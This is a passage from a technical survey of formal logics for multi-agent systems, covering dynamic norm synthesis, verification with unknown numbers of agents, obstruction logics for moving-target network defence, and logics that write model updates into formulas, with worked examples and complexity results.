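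*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) summarises the complexity results. Checking weak implementation is complete for Σ2P, the class of problems of the form "is there a choice that works against all replies?". Here the choice is a combination of strategies, and the replies are the agents' attempts to do better. Finding a norm that weakly implements an objective has the same complexity, because a single guess can include both the norm and the equilibrium. Finding a norm that strongly implements an objective is complete for Σ3P, one level higher, because the norm has to work for every equilibrium.

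### Norms that remember

A fixed law forbids the same actions every time the system returns to a state. It cannot express "no more than three support requests a day" unless the state already records the number of requests. Huang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), introduced *dynamic norms*, whose prohibitions depend on the history. Such a norm is a small machine with these parts:

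- a finite set of norm states, one of which is the initial state;
- a rule that gives the forbidden actions of each agent, based on the norm state and the state of the system;
- a rule that gives the next norm state, based on the same two things.

A fixed law is a norm with a single state. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) describes a crossing where agent 1 travels between north and south and agent 2 between east and west. Each agent can go or do nothing, and they crash if both go at once. No norm may forbid doing nothing. The paper's norm works like a traffic light, alternating at every step between a state that forbids agent 2 from going and one that forbids agent 1 from going.

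No fixed norm can prevent crashes here and also let each agent get across by its own efforts. In the initial state, the norm must forbid one agent to go, or both might. Suppose it forbids agent 2. If agent 1 then does nothing forever, the state never changes, and agent 2 never gets permission. The same happens with the roles reversed. Under the traffic-light norm, each agent gets a turn every second step, whatever the other does. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for an ecosystem of producers and consumers, in which a dynamic norm can make the producers serve each consumer in turn.

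A dynamic norm is equivalent to a fixed law on a larger model whose states also record the norm state. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case a norm needs exponentially many states.

### Synthesising a norm

Alechina and colleagues turn the search for a norm into a search for a strategy:

1. Add a *normative agent* to the game, whose actions are the possible sets of prohibitions. With two agents and two actions there are sixteen.
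2. Record its choice in the state, and remove the prohibited actions from the other agents.
3. Check whether the normative agent has a strategy that makes the objective true. That strategy, written as a finite machine, is the norm.

Step 3 requires ATL with strategy contexts, because the normative agent's strategy has to stay in force while the other agents choose theirs. (If the objective has nested operators, the formula has to release all the other agents at each one, which the published translation omits.)

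In their example, a client can ask a worker for something or wait, and the worker needs two moments of rest after each request. A suitable norm forbids the client to ask while the worker is working and for one step afterwards. A fixed norm would have to forbid asking whenever the worker is resting, because the first moment of rest is the same state as later ones, so the client could never ask again after one request. In the published construction, prohibitions take effect one step after the normative agent chooses them, which is too late for a norm that has to react at once. We can correct this by letting the normative agent move first at each step.

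The computational difficulty of synthesis depends on the objective. A *strategic permission* requires that a coalition have some ability, for example that ambulances can always park at the hospital. A *strategic prohibition* requires that a coalition lack some ability, for example that a group of young offenders cannot organise a road race. Banning fast driving for everyone would stop the race but also slow the ambulances, so the designer must include both requirements in the objective.

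| Problem | Objective | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed law | ATL | P-complete |
| Find a fixed law | ATL | NP-complete |
| Find a dynamic norm | CTL | EXPTIME-complete |
| Find a dynamic norm | strategic permission in ATL* | in 2EXPTIME |
| Find a dynamic norm | strategic prohibition in ATL* | in 3EXPTIME |

Prohibitions are harder because the norm must work against every strategy of the coalition, and the other agents may reply to each one differently, whereas a permission needs only one working strategy, which the algorithm can choose together with the norm. Alechina and colleagues also consider repealing existing norms to meet a new objective. With k norms there are 2ᵏ sets to try, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula.

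Many norms may meet an objective, and some restrict agents more than necessary. Alechina, Logan and Perelli therefore attach a cost to each set of prohibitions. At the crossing, stopping agent 1 might cost 100 if it is an ambulance, while stopping agent 2 costs 1. The designer can limit the highest cost at any single step or the average cost over an infinite run. A short lockdown in a pandemic, for example, has a high cost at each step while it lasts but a low average cost.

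Limiting the cost per step does not make synthesis harder, because the designer can remove the normative agent's actions that exceed the limit. If forbidding more actions never costs less, binary search finds the lowest limit that works. For average cost, there may be no best norm. Suppose the objective requires p to hold again and again, and each occurrence needs a prohibition that costs 1. A norm with n states can impose the prohibition once every n steps, at an average cost of 1/n. Adding states always lowers the average, but no finite norm brings it to 0. For objectives without nested operators, Alechina, Logan and Perelli prove that some finite norm comes as close to the lowest possible average as the designer wishes.

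## Systems that agents join and leave (2016 to 2020)

A norm changes what agents may do, but not which agents are in the system. ATL relies on a fixed set of agents, because a game structure lists its agents and a coalition is a subset of that list. Designers of drone swarms or public servers often do not know how many agents there will be, and want a single check that covers every possible number.

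*Logic-based specification and verification of homogeneous dynamic multi-agent systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2020) distinguishes parametric systems from dynamic ones. In a *parametric* system, the number of agents is unknown but fixed throughout a run, as with a swarm whose size the customer chooses before launch. In a *dynamic* system, the number can change at every step, as when users log in and out of a server.

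### An unknown but fixed number

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (2016) introduced parameterised game structures. Such a structure has a finite number of *templates*, each describing one kind of agent by its local states and available actions. It may also contain individual agents, such as a controller. Choosing how many copies to make of each template gives an ordinary game structure whose states consist of one local state per agent. An agent's next local state depends on its current one, its own action and the set of actions the other agents take. This set shows which actions occur but not how often or who takes them, so the same template works for any number of copies.

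Each agent sees only its own local state and uses a memoryless strategy. If an agent could see the whole state, it could tell how many agents there are, and this would make model checking undecidable. Model checking is also undecidable for agents with partial observation and perfect recall, even when the number of agents is known.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's logic, parameterised ATL, replaces agents' names with variables. The formula ∀v⟨⟨v⟩⟩F lock(v) means that every copy of a template can ensure that it eventually gets the lock on a shared resource. Since the copies are interchangeable, checking one copy in each system is enough. But the formula has to be true for every number of copies, so there are infinitely many systems to check. They leave out the "next" operator and put all quantifiers at the front, because formulas that nest quantifiers and use "next" can count the agents.

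The problem is still undecidable. The proof simulates *broadcast protocols*, in which one process sends a message and all the others receive it in the same step. An agent can complete the action "send" only if the set of the others' actions is exactly {receive}. If two agents try to send at once, neither has a transition, so a sender must be the only one even though agents cannot count each other. No algorithm can decide for all broadcast protocols whether a desired event eventually happens whatever the number of processes, so none can decide the corresponding problem for parameterised game structures.

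Kouvaros and Lomuscio then define a class of structures for which model checking is decidable. In this class, only one agent at a time can enter certain local states, which represent shared resources, and it must return to an initial local state in the next step. Any number of agents can enter the other local states. The class also requires that if an agent can move only when some other agent performs action b, performing b does not change that other agent's local state. Otherwise each such move could leave one fewer agent able to perform b. In a system of ten agents, an agent might then get the resource nine times and never again, so the model-checking result would depend on the number of agents.

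To check a structure in this class, we build one finite *abstract model*. It tracks the agents mentioned in the formula individually. For all the others, it records only which local states contain at least one agent. If a train can be outside a tunnel, waiting or inside, there are at most eight possible records for each kind of train, however many trains there are. The formula is true for every number of agents if and only if it is true in the abstract model. Without the condition on helpers, the abstract model would contain runs that no real system has, because "at least one agent is outside" could remain true after any number of agents had left.

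In the main example, prioritised and normal trains share a tunnel that holds one train. A controller decides which train may enter, and considers a normal train's request only at a step when no prioritised train makes one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that two prioritised trains can keep the normal trains out forever, but one cannot. When there are two, one uses the tunnel while the other keeps making requests. A single prioritised train cannot make a request during the step in which it leaves the tunnel, so the controller can then consider a request from a normal train.

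This counterexample covers only a train that enters the tunnel. Under the published rules, a single prioritised train can also make a request at every step and never enter, so the controller never serves the normal trains. One train is therefore enough to block the tunnel, contrary to the reported result. A second is needed only if the prioritised trains are also meant to use the tunnel.

Lomuscio and Pirovano (2020), in *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, add probabilities. Their formulas can express, for example, that agent 2 and the environment can ensure with probability at least 0.5 that agent 1 never reaches a decision. Each agent has an idle action that leaves its state unchanged and that the others cannot notice, so it can behave as if it were absent. Their verification method always gives an answer when the goal must be met within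 a fixed number of steps, but may fail to give one otherwise. It does not allow nested strategic operators.

A player may also find out during a run how many others there are. *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) studies a single player who has to reach a target against an unknown number of opponents. Suppose the player passes through a corridor and then chooses between two doors. The corridor is quiet if there are at most two opponents and noisy if there are more. The left door leads to the target in the first case and the right door in the second, and a wrong choice is final. Neither door works for every number of opponents, but choosing left after quiet and right after noise does.

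The algorithm finds such strategies by adding to each position the set of numbers the player still considers possible. After the quiet corridor, this set is {1, 2}. There can be exponentially many sets, and deciding whether the player can win is PSPACE-complete. But a player who can win with one set can also win with any smaller non-empty set, because the same strategy still works. Bertrand and colleagues therefore store only the largest winning sets at each position, which show how little the player needs to know there. On games derived from logical formulas, their algorithms solved much larger instances than an earlier search method, but they were slower on many artificial games that the player can win.

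### Counting agents instead of naming them

For dynamic systems, De Masellis and Goranko drop both names and local states. All agents share a single system state. In each state, they have the same available actions, and the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. Agents can always idle, but idling agents are not counted. An agent that has left is treated like one that idles.

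Each transition has a *guard*, which specifies the numbers for which the transition happens. Guards are formulas of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition and comparison of natural numbers but no multiplication of variables. An algorithm can decide whether a given statement in this arithmetic is true. For every state and every combination of numbers, exactly one guard on the transitions leaving that state must hold.

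Take a committee that votes repeatedly on a motion until it reaches a decision with at least four votes. At each step, every member votes yes, votes no or abstains, which is the idle action. The model has three states: open, adopted and dropped. The last two are final, and the guards in the open state are:

- to adopted: yes + no ≥ 4 and yes > no;
- to dropped: yes + no ≥ 4 and yes ≤ no;
- back to open: yes + no < 4.

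*Controllable* agents follow a common strategy, while *uncontrollable* agents may act in any way. The strategic operator ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ means that C controllable agents have a strategy to achieve the goal against N uncontrollable ones. Strategies are memoryless and specify how many of the C agents take each action in each state, but not which ones.

Suppose the controllable agents support the motion. The table gives the truth values in the open state.

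| Supporters | Others | ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩F adopted | ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩G ¬dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | false | true |
| 3 | 3 | false | true |
| 3 | 4 | false | false |
| 4 | 3 | true | true |
| 4 | 4 | false | false |

Three supporters cannot get the motion adopted against two others, because the others can abstain and leave the committee one vote short. Against three others, the supporters have to abstain to save the motion, because if they all voted yes, the others could vote no and the motion would fail on a tie. Four supporters win against three others by voting yes.

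Adding controllable agents never makes a goal harder to ensure, since the extra ones can idle, and adding uncontrollable agents never makes it easier. If ⟨⟨4, 3⟩⟩ψ holds, then four or more controllable agents can ensure ψ against three or fewer uncontrollable ones. Within the scope of one operator, N is an upper limit on the number of uncontrollable agents, and the number taking part can vary from step to step.

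We nest operators to change the limits themselves. The formula ⟨⟨3, 3⟩⟩G⟨⟨5, 3⟩⟩X adopted means that three supporters can ensure that, whenever two more arrive, the five of them can get the motion adopted at the next step. It is true in the open state because the three can abstain until the other two arrive. De Masellis and Goranko use the same method for a fortress that has to hold out against an army that grows each day. The formula determines which changes in number to consider, and the model does not include arrivals as events.

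The numbers can also be variables, y₁ for controllable and y₂ for uncontrollable agents, and quantifiers can bind them. In the open state, ∀y₂∃y₁⟨⟨y₁, y₂⟩⟩X adopted is true, because for any number of others, a large enough number of supporters can win. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃y₁∀y₂⟨⟨y₁, y₂⟩⟩X adopted, which is false because no fixed number of supporters wins against arbitrarily many others. A quantified variable may occur only under an even number of negations, so raising its value can change the formula's truth in only one direction.

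### Model checking by arithmetic

The algorithm keeps the fixed-point loops of ATL but replaces the one-step function Pre with a question in arithmetic:

1. Rewrite the formula so that every quantifier stands directly in front of the strategic operator that uses its variable.
2. To find out whether C agents can force the next state into a target set against N others, ask in each state: are there numbers of controllable agents for each action, adding up to C, such that for all numbers of uncontrollable agents adding up to N, the totals satisfy a guard that leads into the target set?
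3. If C or N is a variable, put its quantifier in front of this question.

In the committee with C = 4 and N = 3, the loop for ⟨⟨4, 3⟩⟩F adopted starts with the target set {adopted}. It then checks whether the four supporters can divide into yes votes, no votes and abstentions so that both conditions for adoption hold however the other three divide. They can do this by all voting yes, so the loop adds the open state in the next round and then stops.

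Step 1 is possible only because the model has finitely many states. Suppose a formula requires a number y₁ of agents that can keep the system in states from which y₁ agents can ensure p. The rewritten formula allows a different number for each of these states. A finite model has a largest such number, which works for all of these states because extra agents do no harm. An infinite model may have no largest number. The rewritten formula is longer than the original by at most a constant factor.

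The model's size depends on the number of states and actions and the length of the guards, with numbers written in binary, so raising the committee's threshold from four votes to a million adds only a few digits. In general, the complexity of model checking lies between EXPTIME and EXPSPACE. The algorithm may need exponential time, with a small fixed number of alternations between "there are numbers" and "for all numbers". If there is a fixed limit on the number of either controllable or uncontrollable agents, model checking is NP-complete. If the number of actions also has a fixed limit, it is P-complete, as for ATL.

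### What identical agents make possible, and what they rule out

Ten committee members with three options each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, but only 66 possible counts of how many members chose each option. A guard is also the same length for ten members as for ten thousand, so a finite model can describe a population with no upper limit.

In exchange, the logic cannot refer to a particular agent. It cannot express that the committee's chair has a casting vote, or that each member may vote only once, since no state records who has voted. Parameterised game structures give agents their own local states, but they cannot express a majority because their transitions cannot depend on how many agents choose an action.

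De Masellis and Goranko sketch an extension with several types of agent, each with its own actions and its own pair of numbers in the strategic operator. A chair could then be the only agent of its type. They expect the algorithm to carry over directly, but Goranko still lists the extension as future work in *Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (2024). Lomuscio and Pirovano also state that their results for identical agents extend to a finite number of templates.

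Other researchers give the agents individual positions but keep their number fixed during a run. In *Synthesizing safe coalition strategies* (2020), the players stand in a fixed order, and the next state depends on the word their actions form, such as *aab* for three players. *Reach together* (2025) gives an example where the players must reach a target without knowing how many they are. They succeed if only the last player plays *b*, fail if nobody does, and otherwise try again. Their strategy is for player i to play *b* in round i while everyone else plays *a*, so k players reach the target in round k. Exactly one player plays *b* in every round, so a guard that only counts actions could not distinguish the successful round from the others.

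When a single player faces all the others, the order of the opponents does not affect what the player can ensure, because the opponents can coordinate anyway. Identities cause difficulties in most other settings, and Bertrand and colleagues note that they often make even simple properties undecidable when the number of agents is unknown.

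## An opponent who blocks moves for one step (2023 to 2025)

During a run, an opponent can change which moves are possible in response to where the other agents have gone. The logician Johan van Benthem introduced a simple model of this, the *sabotage game*, in the early 2000s. A traveller moves along the edges of a graph towards a goal, and at the start of each round a demon permanently deletes one edge. As *Losing Connection* (2018) points out, the demon may delete any edge in the graph, not only one at the traveller's current position.

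What can still happen therefore depends on both the traveller's location and the remaining edges. A graph with 40 edges has more than a trillion possible sets of remaining edges. Deciding whether the traveller can win is PSPACE-hard. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) turns sabotage games into game structures and uses ATL* to express that a player has a winning strategy, but the states must encode which edges are missing.

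### Edges that come back

*Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023) limits the demon to blocking edges at the traveller's current state, for one step. The model is a finite graph in which every state has at least one outgoing edge and every edge has a cost, a positive whole number. A round with bound n goes as follows:

1. The demon disables some of the edges that leave the current state. Together they may cost at most n, and at least one edge must stay open.
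2. The traveller moves along an open edge.
3. All the disabled edges come back.

A strategy for the demon specifies which edges to disable after each history. The formula ⟨†n⟩ψ is true in a state if the demon has a strategy within bound n such that ψ holds on every run the traveller can still take. As in ATL, ψ contains a single temporal operator. The bound applies to each round separately, so disabling edges in one round does not reduce how much the demon can disable in the next.

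With bound 0, the demon cannot disable any edges, so ⟨†0⟩ means the same as CTL's "on every run", and Obstruction Logic contains CTL. If every edge costs 1, ⟨†n⟩X φ means that φ holds in at least one possible next state and fails in at most n of them.

Suppose the traveller is a burglar in a building with these connections:

| From | Edges, with costs |
|---|---|
| street | to lobby (1), to office (1) |
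| lobby | to street (1), to vault (2) |
| office | to lobby (1), to vault (1) |
| vault | to vault (1) |

In the street, ⟨†1⟩G ¬vault is false. If the demon closes the edge to the lobby, the burglar enters the office, where the bound lets the demon close only one of the two edges. If the demon closes the one to the vault, the burglar goes to the lobby, where closing the edge to the vault would exceed the bound. But ⟨†2⟩G ¬vault is true, because the demon can close the edge to the vault whenever the burglar is in the lobby or the office. No bound lets the demon keep the burglar in the street, because one of the two edges there must stay open.

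### Why checking stays polynomial

The model-checking algorithm uses the same loops as for ATL, with a different one-step function in place of Pre. Given a bound n and a set T of target states, the function returns each state that meets two conditions:

- at least one of its edges leads into T;
- its edges that lead outside T cost at most n in total.

To force the traveller into T, the demon must disable every edge that leads outside T, and it gains nothing by disabling others. The algorithm therefore only adds up the costs of the edges leading outside T, without searching through sets of edges. For ⟨†n⟩G ¬vault, it starts with all the states and removes those from which the demon cannot keep the burglar inside the current set.

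| Round | Bound 1 | Bound 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | street, lobby, office, vault | street, lobby, office, vault |
| 1 | street, lobby, office | street, lobby, office |
| 2 | street, office | unchanged (stable) |
| 3 | street | |
| 4 | none | |

With bound 1, the lobby drops out of the set first because its edge to the vault costs 2. The office drops out next because the demon would now have to close both of its edges. The street then drops out because none of its edges lead into the set.

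The edges come back after every move, so a position in this game is just a state, and each loop ends after at most as many rounds as there are states. The result also gives the demon a memoryless strategy of closing the edges that lead out of the final set. Catta and colleagues prove that memory never helps the demon and that model checking is P-complete, as for CTL and ATL. A shorter account, *Reasoning About Dynamic Game Models Using Obstruction Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and Malvone, 2023), gives a running time quadratic in the number of states.

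We could express the same game in ATL by adding a state for every set of edges that the demon might disable. This can make the model exponentially larger. At a state with 20 outgoing edges of cost 1, a demon with bound 10 has 616,666 sets to choose from. The added states also depend on the bound, so a formula with several bounds needs several structures.

A memoryless demon disables the same edges on every visit, much like a social law. But finding a social law is NP-complete, because one law has to work for the whole formula, whereas the demon can choose again at each nested ⟨†n⟩.

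### A defence that reacts to each attack

Catta, Leneutre and Malvone designed the logic for network security. In an attack graph, each state records what an attacker has achieved so far, and each edge is a step the attacker can take next. The defender, who plays the demon, uses *moving target defence*: reconfiguring part of the system so that a particular step fails if the attacker tries it now, though it may succeed later. Reconfiguring interrupts the service, so the cost of an edge represents the length of the interruption, and the bound represents how much interruption the operator accepts at any one time.

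Their example has six states, s₀ to s₅. In s₁, s₃ and s₅ the attacker has root access (full control) to a critical server, and on reaching s₅ the attacker also reveals their identity. The defender has two requirements, evaluated in s₀:

- ⟨†3⟩G(¬root ∨ ⟨†3⟩F identified): whenever the attacker has root access, the defender can ensure that identification follows.
- ⟨†5⟩(¬root W identified): the attacker has no root access before being identified. The operator W ("weak until") works like "until", except that the second condition need never occur if the first holds forever.

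Catta and colleagues show that both are true. For the first, the defender closes the edges from s₁ to s₂ and from s₃ to s₄, which leaves the attacker only the path from s₁ through s₃ to s₅. A bound below 3 is not enough. For the second, the defender closes every edge into s₁ and s₃, which forces the attacker through s₀, s₂, s₄ and s₅. This strategy never costs more than 4 in one round, so a bound of 4 would be enough instead of 5.

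The first result depends on the attacker always moving to another state. Catta, Leneutre and Malvone assume that an attacker whose step fails stays in the same state, but their graph has no edge from s₁ or s₃ back to itself. An attacker who could stay in s₁ would keep root access and never reach s₅. The defender would then have to keep the attacker out of s₁ and s₃, as in the second strategy. The second result does not depend on the attacker moving, because an attacker who stays in s₀, s₂ or s₄ has no root access.

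One-step blocking suits defences that detect an attack and counter it as it happens, provided the defender always knows which state the attacker has reached. It is less suitable for a defender with a limited total budget. If a burglar keeps walking back and forth between the street and the lobby, the demon must spend 2 on every visit to the lobby, with no limit on the total. Capping the total would require each position to record the remaining budget as well. The demon also cannot prepare in advance. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) points out that Obstruction Logic cannot express removing a vulnerable path long before the attacker gets there.

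### Several travellers

*Obstruction Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and colleagues, 2024) replaces the traveller with the agents of a game structure. Each joint action in each state has a cost, and the demon disables joint actions within the bound, leaving at least one. The formula ⟦A⟧ₙψ means that the demon has a strategy within bound n such that, for every strategy of coalition A that the demon does not block completely, at least one of the remaining runs satisfies ψ. With bound 0, this is ATL's ⟦A⟧ψ, "A cannot prevent ψ". With a higher bound, it means that the demon can make A unable to prevent ψ.

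In the courier model, let the joint action "courier goes, doorkeeper opens" cost 2 in the hall and every other joint action cost 1. Then the following hold in the hall:

- ⟦courier⟧₀G ¬inside is true, because the doorkeeper may keep the door shut.
- ⟦courier, doorkeeper⟧₁G ¬inside is false, because the two can get the courier inside by a joint action that the demon cannot afford to disable.
- ⟦courier, doorkeeper⟧₂G ¬inside is true.

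In the last case, the courier can still go and the doorkeeper can still open, but not at the same time. This makes the logic suitable for modeling attacks that need several attackers to act at once, such as wormhole attacks on wireless networks.

If A leaves out some agents, the formula guarantees only that A cannot force the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each want root access to a server, and the network is compromised if both have it while David has access to a certain resource. Blocking a joint action costs 1, 2 or 3. Catta and colleagues report that 3 is the smallest bound with which the demon can prevent Alice and Bob from forcing this outcome. The outcome may still occur if David happens to cooperate. The formula rules it out on every run only if the coalition also includes David.

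Model checking remains polynomial, again because the algorithm only adds costs. If A has a choice that leads outside the target set whatever the other agents do, the demon must disable every joint action that includes it. The algorithm adds the costs of these joint actions and compares the sum with the bound.

### Several demons

Defenders may also have to cooperate. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) has several demons, each with its own actions and costs, and their joint action determines which edges close. The formula ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ₙψ means that the demons in D can ensure ψ at a total cost of at most n per round, whatever the other demons do. Unlike the single demon, they may close every edge at a state, so a run can end.

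The example has three security teams. Team 1 protects the office network of one company, team 2 protects the same company's industrial control system, and team 3 protects the network of a second company, which contains the attacker's target. An attacker can break into either company's network, steal credentials there for the control system, and use the control system to reach the target. The break-ins, and some of the final attacks from the control system, cost too much to block. Teams 1 and 2 cannot protect the target, because the attacker can steal the credentials from the second company's network. Teams 1 and 3 can protect it by blocking the theft in both networks.

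Model checking is P-complete if the demons see the whole state. If they see only part of it, the problem is undecidable with perfect recall and in Δ2P with memoryless uniform strategies, as in ATL.

### Time limits and probabilities

A defence may have to work within a deadline. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (Cortes, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks that measure real time. The traveller can use an edge only at certain clock values, and doing so may reset some of the clocks. Since there are infinitely many clock values, the model-checking algorithm groups them into a finite number of zones, each described by inequalities. Model checking is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL with clocks. Cortes and colleagues added the algorithm to the model checker VITAMIN and tested it on two simple families of graphs. The largest graphs had 30 locations and took less than 40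 milliseconds on average to check.

They also return to the attack graph and require the defender to identify an attacker with root access within three time units. They report that bound 3 is enough, but their formula starts the clock only once, at the beginning of the run. After three time units, an attacker in s₅ still has root access and the deadline has passed, so the formula is false. The clock has to restart whenever the formula checks for identification:

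⟨†3⟩G(¬root ∨ j.⟨†3⟩F(j ≤ 3 ∧ identified))

Here "j." sets the clock j to zero. The model must also limit how long the attacker can wait in a state, since the demon cannot block waiting.

In *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Leneutre, Malvone and Ortiz, 2025), the traveller moves at random with known probabilities, and a formula compares the probability of ψ with a threshold. The paper's example has three countermeasures, with costs 5, 1 and 3. One requirement is that a defender with bound 4 can keep the attacker's probability of ever reaching either of two target states below 0.1. This bound allows the second and third countermeasures together, but not the first.

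The definition does not redistribute a disabled edge's probability to the remaining edges. Suppose the traveller moves to a safe or an unsafe state with probability 0.5 each. If the demon disables the edge to the unsafe state, the traveller can only go to the safe one, but the probability of "safe next" is still 0.5. Blocking can therefore help keep a probability below a threshold, but it can never raise a probability above a threshold.

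Leneutre and colleagues place model checking in P, as it is for probabilistic CTL. But adding up costs is no longer enough. If several edges lead to danger and closing them all would exceed the demon's cost limit, it has to find the set within that limit that removes the most probability. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when the costs are large numbers written in binary. So unless P equals NP, the polynomial bound can hold in general only if costs are small.

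## Updates written into the formula (2021 to 2026)

When a demon blocks an edge in Obstruction Logic, the edge reopens after one step. Many changes to real systems last longer and are planned in advance. Before a company upgrades an automated contract, or a building manager takes away the doorkeeper's key, they may want to know what the agents will be able to ensure afterwards. With ATL, they would have to build a second model by hand.

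Logicians who study knowledge already had a way to write model changes into a formula. Their *dynamic epistemic logic* has operators [π], where π is an update, and [π]φ is true in a state if φ is true there after π has changed the model. For example, the visitor in the dark room has forgotten whether the lamp was red or green. If the host truthfully announces that it was red, the update deletes every state where it was green. In the state dark-red, "the visitor knows that the lamp was red" is false, but "after the announcement, the visitor knows that the lamp was red" is true.

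On game structures, the same operator lets a formula compare a system before and after an update. If "safe" stands for a strategic formula, then safe ∧ [π]safe means that the system is safe now and will still be safe after the update.

### Granting and revoking the power to decide

Formulas could describe changes in agents' powers before anyone applied this idea to game structures. In *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014), each agent controls some yes-or-no variables, and a formula can express what a coalition could achieve after agent i gives control of a variable to agent j. Exactly one agent controls each variable at any time, so powers can only be transferred between agents. Model checking for this logic is in PSPACE, as *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) confirms.

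*Dynamic Coalition Logic* (Galimullin and Ågotnes, 2021) lets updates create and destroy powers. The motivation was smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. For example, a contract might let a company's three directors make financial decisions by majority. If an employee replaces a director who made suspicious transactions, the next block of the chain has to record who can now decide what.

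Their updates extend coalition logic, which describes what agents can force in one step. They grant or revoke *dictatorial power*, a single agent's ability to force a particular next state whatever the others do. In one example, a host and a guest start without coffee. The host can pour coffee for both of them, pour it only for the host, or do nothing, while the guest can only wait. The update gives the guest a new action in every state where the guest has no coffee, and this action always leads to the state where both have coffee. The formula ⟨⟨guest⟩⟩X guest-has-coffee is false at the start but becomes true when prefixed with the update. After the update, the host can no longer guarantee being the only one with coffee.

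An update may not give dictatorial power to two agents in the same state, since they might force different outcomes. An update revokes powers by listing the ones to keep and removing every other action with which an agent can force the next state on its own. It must leave every agent at least one action. If an update breaks these rules, [π]φ is true by default, whereas the companion operator ⟨π⟩φ is true only if the update is possible and φ holds after it.

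Both granting and revoking make coalition logic strictly more expressive, and neither can replace the other. Two models with one agent show how granting adds expressive power. The first has a single state, where p holds and which leads only to itself. The second adds a state where p fails, with no transition between the two states. Every coalition logic formula has the same truth value at the p-state in both models. If an update gives the agent the power to go from p-states to states where p fails, the agent can use it only in the second model. An update can therefore make previously unreachable states relevant.

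Galimullin and Ågotnes prove in *Dictatorial Dynamic Coalition Logic* that model checking remains P-complete despite the extra expressiveness. Each update applies to all states that meet its conditions, so the updated model is the same wherever we evaluate the formula. Their follow-up, *Action Models for Coalition Logic* (2022), adapts action models, which dynamic epistemic logic uses for events such as private announcements.

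### Names for states and three basic updates

In *Changing the Rules of the Game*, Galimullin and colleagues extend full ATL instead of its one-step fragment. Their Logic for ATL Model Building (LAMB) composes large changes from small ones, each at a particular place in the model. To identify the place, LAMB gives every state at least one name, and no two states share a name. A name α is also a formula, true only in the state it names. The formula @α φ means that φ is true in the state named α, wherever we evaluate it. ATL with these two additions is *hybrid ATL*, and LAMB adds three updates to it:

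- **p(α) := ψ** gives the proposition p, in the state named α, the truth value that ψ has in the current state.
- **α –(joint action)→ β** redirects one transition, so that this joint action now leads from α to β.
- **○α** adds a state with the new name α. No proposition is true there, and every joint action leads back to it.

If either of the first two updates uses a name that no state has, that update changes nothing. The "current state" in the first update is the state where we evaluate the formula, which need not be α.

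In the courier model, let o, h and i be the names of the outside, the hall and the inside. The loss of the doorkeeper's key amounts to one redirection. This formula, evaluated outside, compares the two situations:

⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside ∧ [h –(go, open)→ h] ¬⟨⟨courier, doorkeeper⟩⟩F inside

It is true: the two can get the courier inside now, but they will be unable to do so once opening the door has no effect. Several updates in a row can describe a larger change, such as a locker where the courier can leave a parcel if the door is shut. With ⊤ for a formula that is always true, we can write:

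[○k] [stored(k) := ⊤] [h –(go, shut)→ k] ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F(inside ∨ stored)

This is also true outside. The courier goes twice, and the second step leads inside if the door is open or to the locker if it is shut. Without the locker, the courier could not ensure this.

In LAMB's game structures, all agents have the same actions in every state. An update can make an action useless by redirecting the transitions that involve it, but it cannot remove or add actions, so it can never leave an agent without one.

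Galimullin and colleagues also use the three updates to encode norms that impose sanctions. Take the fine for an eastbound train that moves when both trains are waiting at the tunnel. Recording it requires a copy of the state where the eastbound train is in the tunnel and the westbound one is waiting. Let each state's name give the position of the eastbound train and then that of the westbound one, with a for away, w for waiting and t for in the tunnel, and let cr be the crash. Joint actions also list the eastbound train first. The fine then takes eight updates:

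1. Add the copy with ○f.
2. Set its propositions with east-in(f) := ⊤ and fined(f) := ⊤.
3. Give it the same outgoing transitions as tw, with f –(idle, idle)→ tw, f –(move, idle)→ aw, f –(idle, move)→ cr and f –(move, move)→ at.
4. Send the offence to the copy with ww –(move, idle)→ f.

If both trains move from ww, they crash, so recording the fine in that case also requires a copy of the crash state. LAMB changes one named state at a time, so a rule covering a thousand states needs at least a thousand updates. In dynamic coalition logic, by contrast, a single formula can select all the states to which an update applies.

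### Why redirecting transitions adds expressiveness

Suppose two agents in a state α each press button 0 or 1. In model M the system stays in α if the buttons match, and in model N it stays if they differ. Otherwise it moves to a state β, where it remains forever.

| Joint action in α | M | N | M after α –(0, 0)→ β | N after α –(0, 0)→ β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | α | β | β | β |
| 0, 1 | β | α | β | α |
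| 1, 0 | β | α | β | α |
| 1, 1 | α | β | α | β |

Exchanging the labels on agent 2's buttons turns M into N. Formulas of hybrid ATL do not mention actions, so none of them can tell the two models apart. But consider this LAMB formula in α:

[α –(0, 0)→ β] ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X β

The formula is true in M, because after the update agent 1 can force β by pressing 0. It is false in N, because the redirected transition already led to β, so agent 1 still cannot determine the outcome alone. Redirecting one transition thus reveals which other joint actions share a component with it. Galimullin and colleagues use such a pair of models to prove that LAMB is strictly more expressive than hybrid ATL.

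Setting propositions adds no expressiveness, because we can rewrite any formula that contains such an update. When we evaluate [p(α) := ψ]φ in a given state, ψ is either true or false there. If it is true, p holds after the update in all the states where it held before and also in α. If it is false, p holds where it held before, except in α. The formula is therefore equivalent to

(ψ ∧ φ⁺) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ φ⁻)

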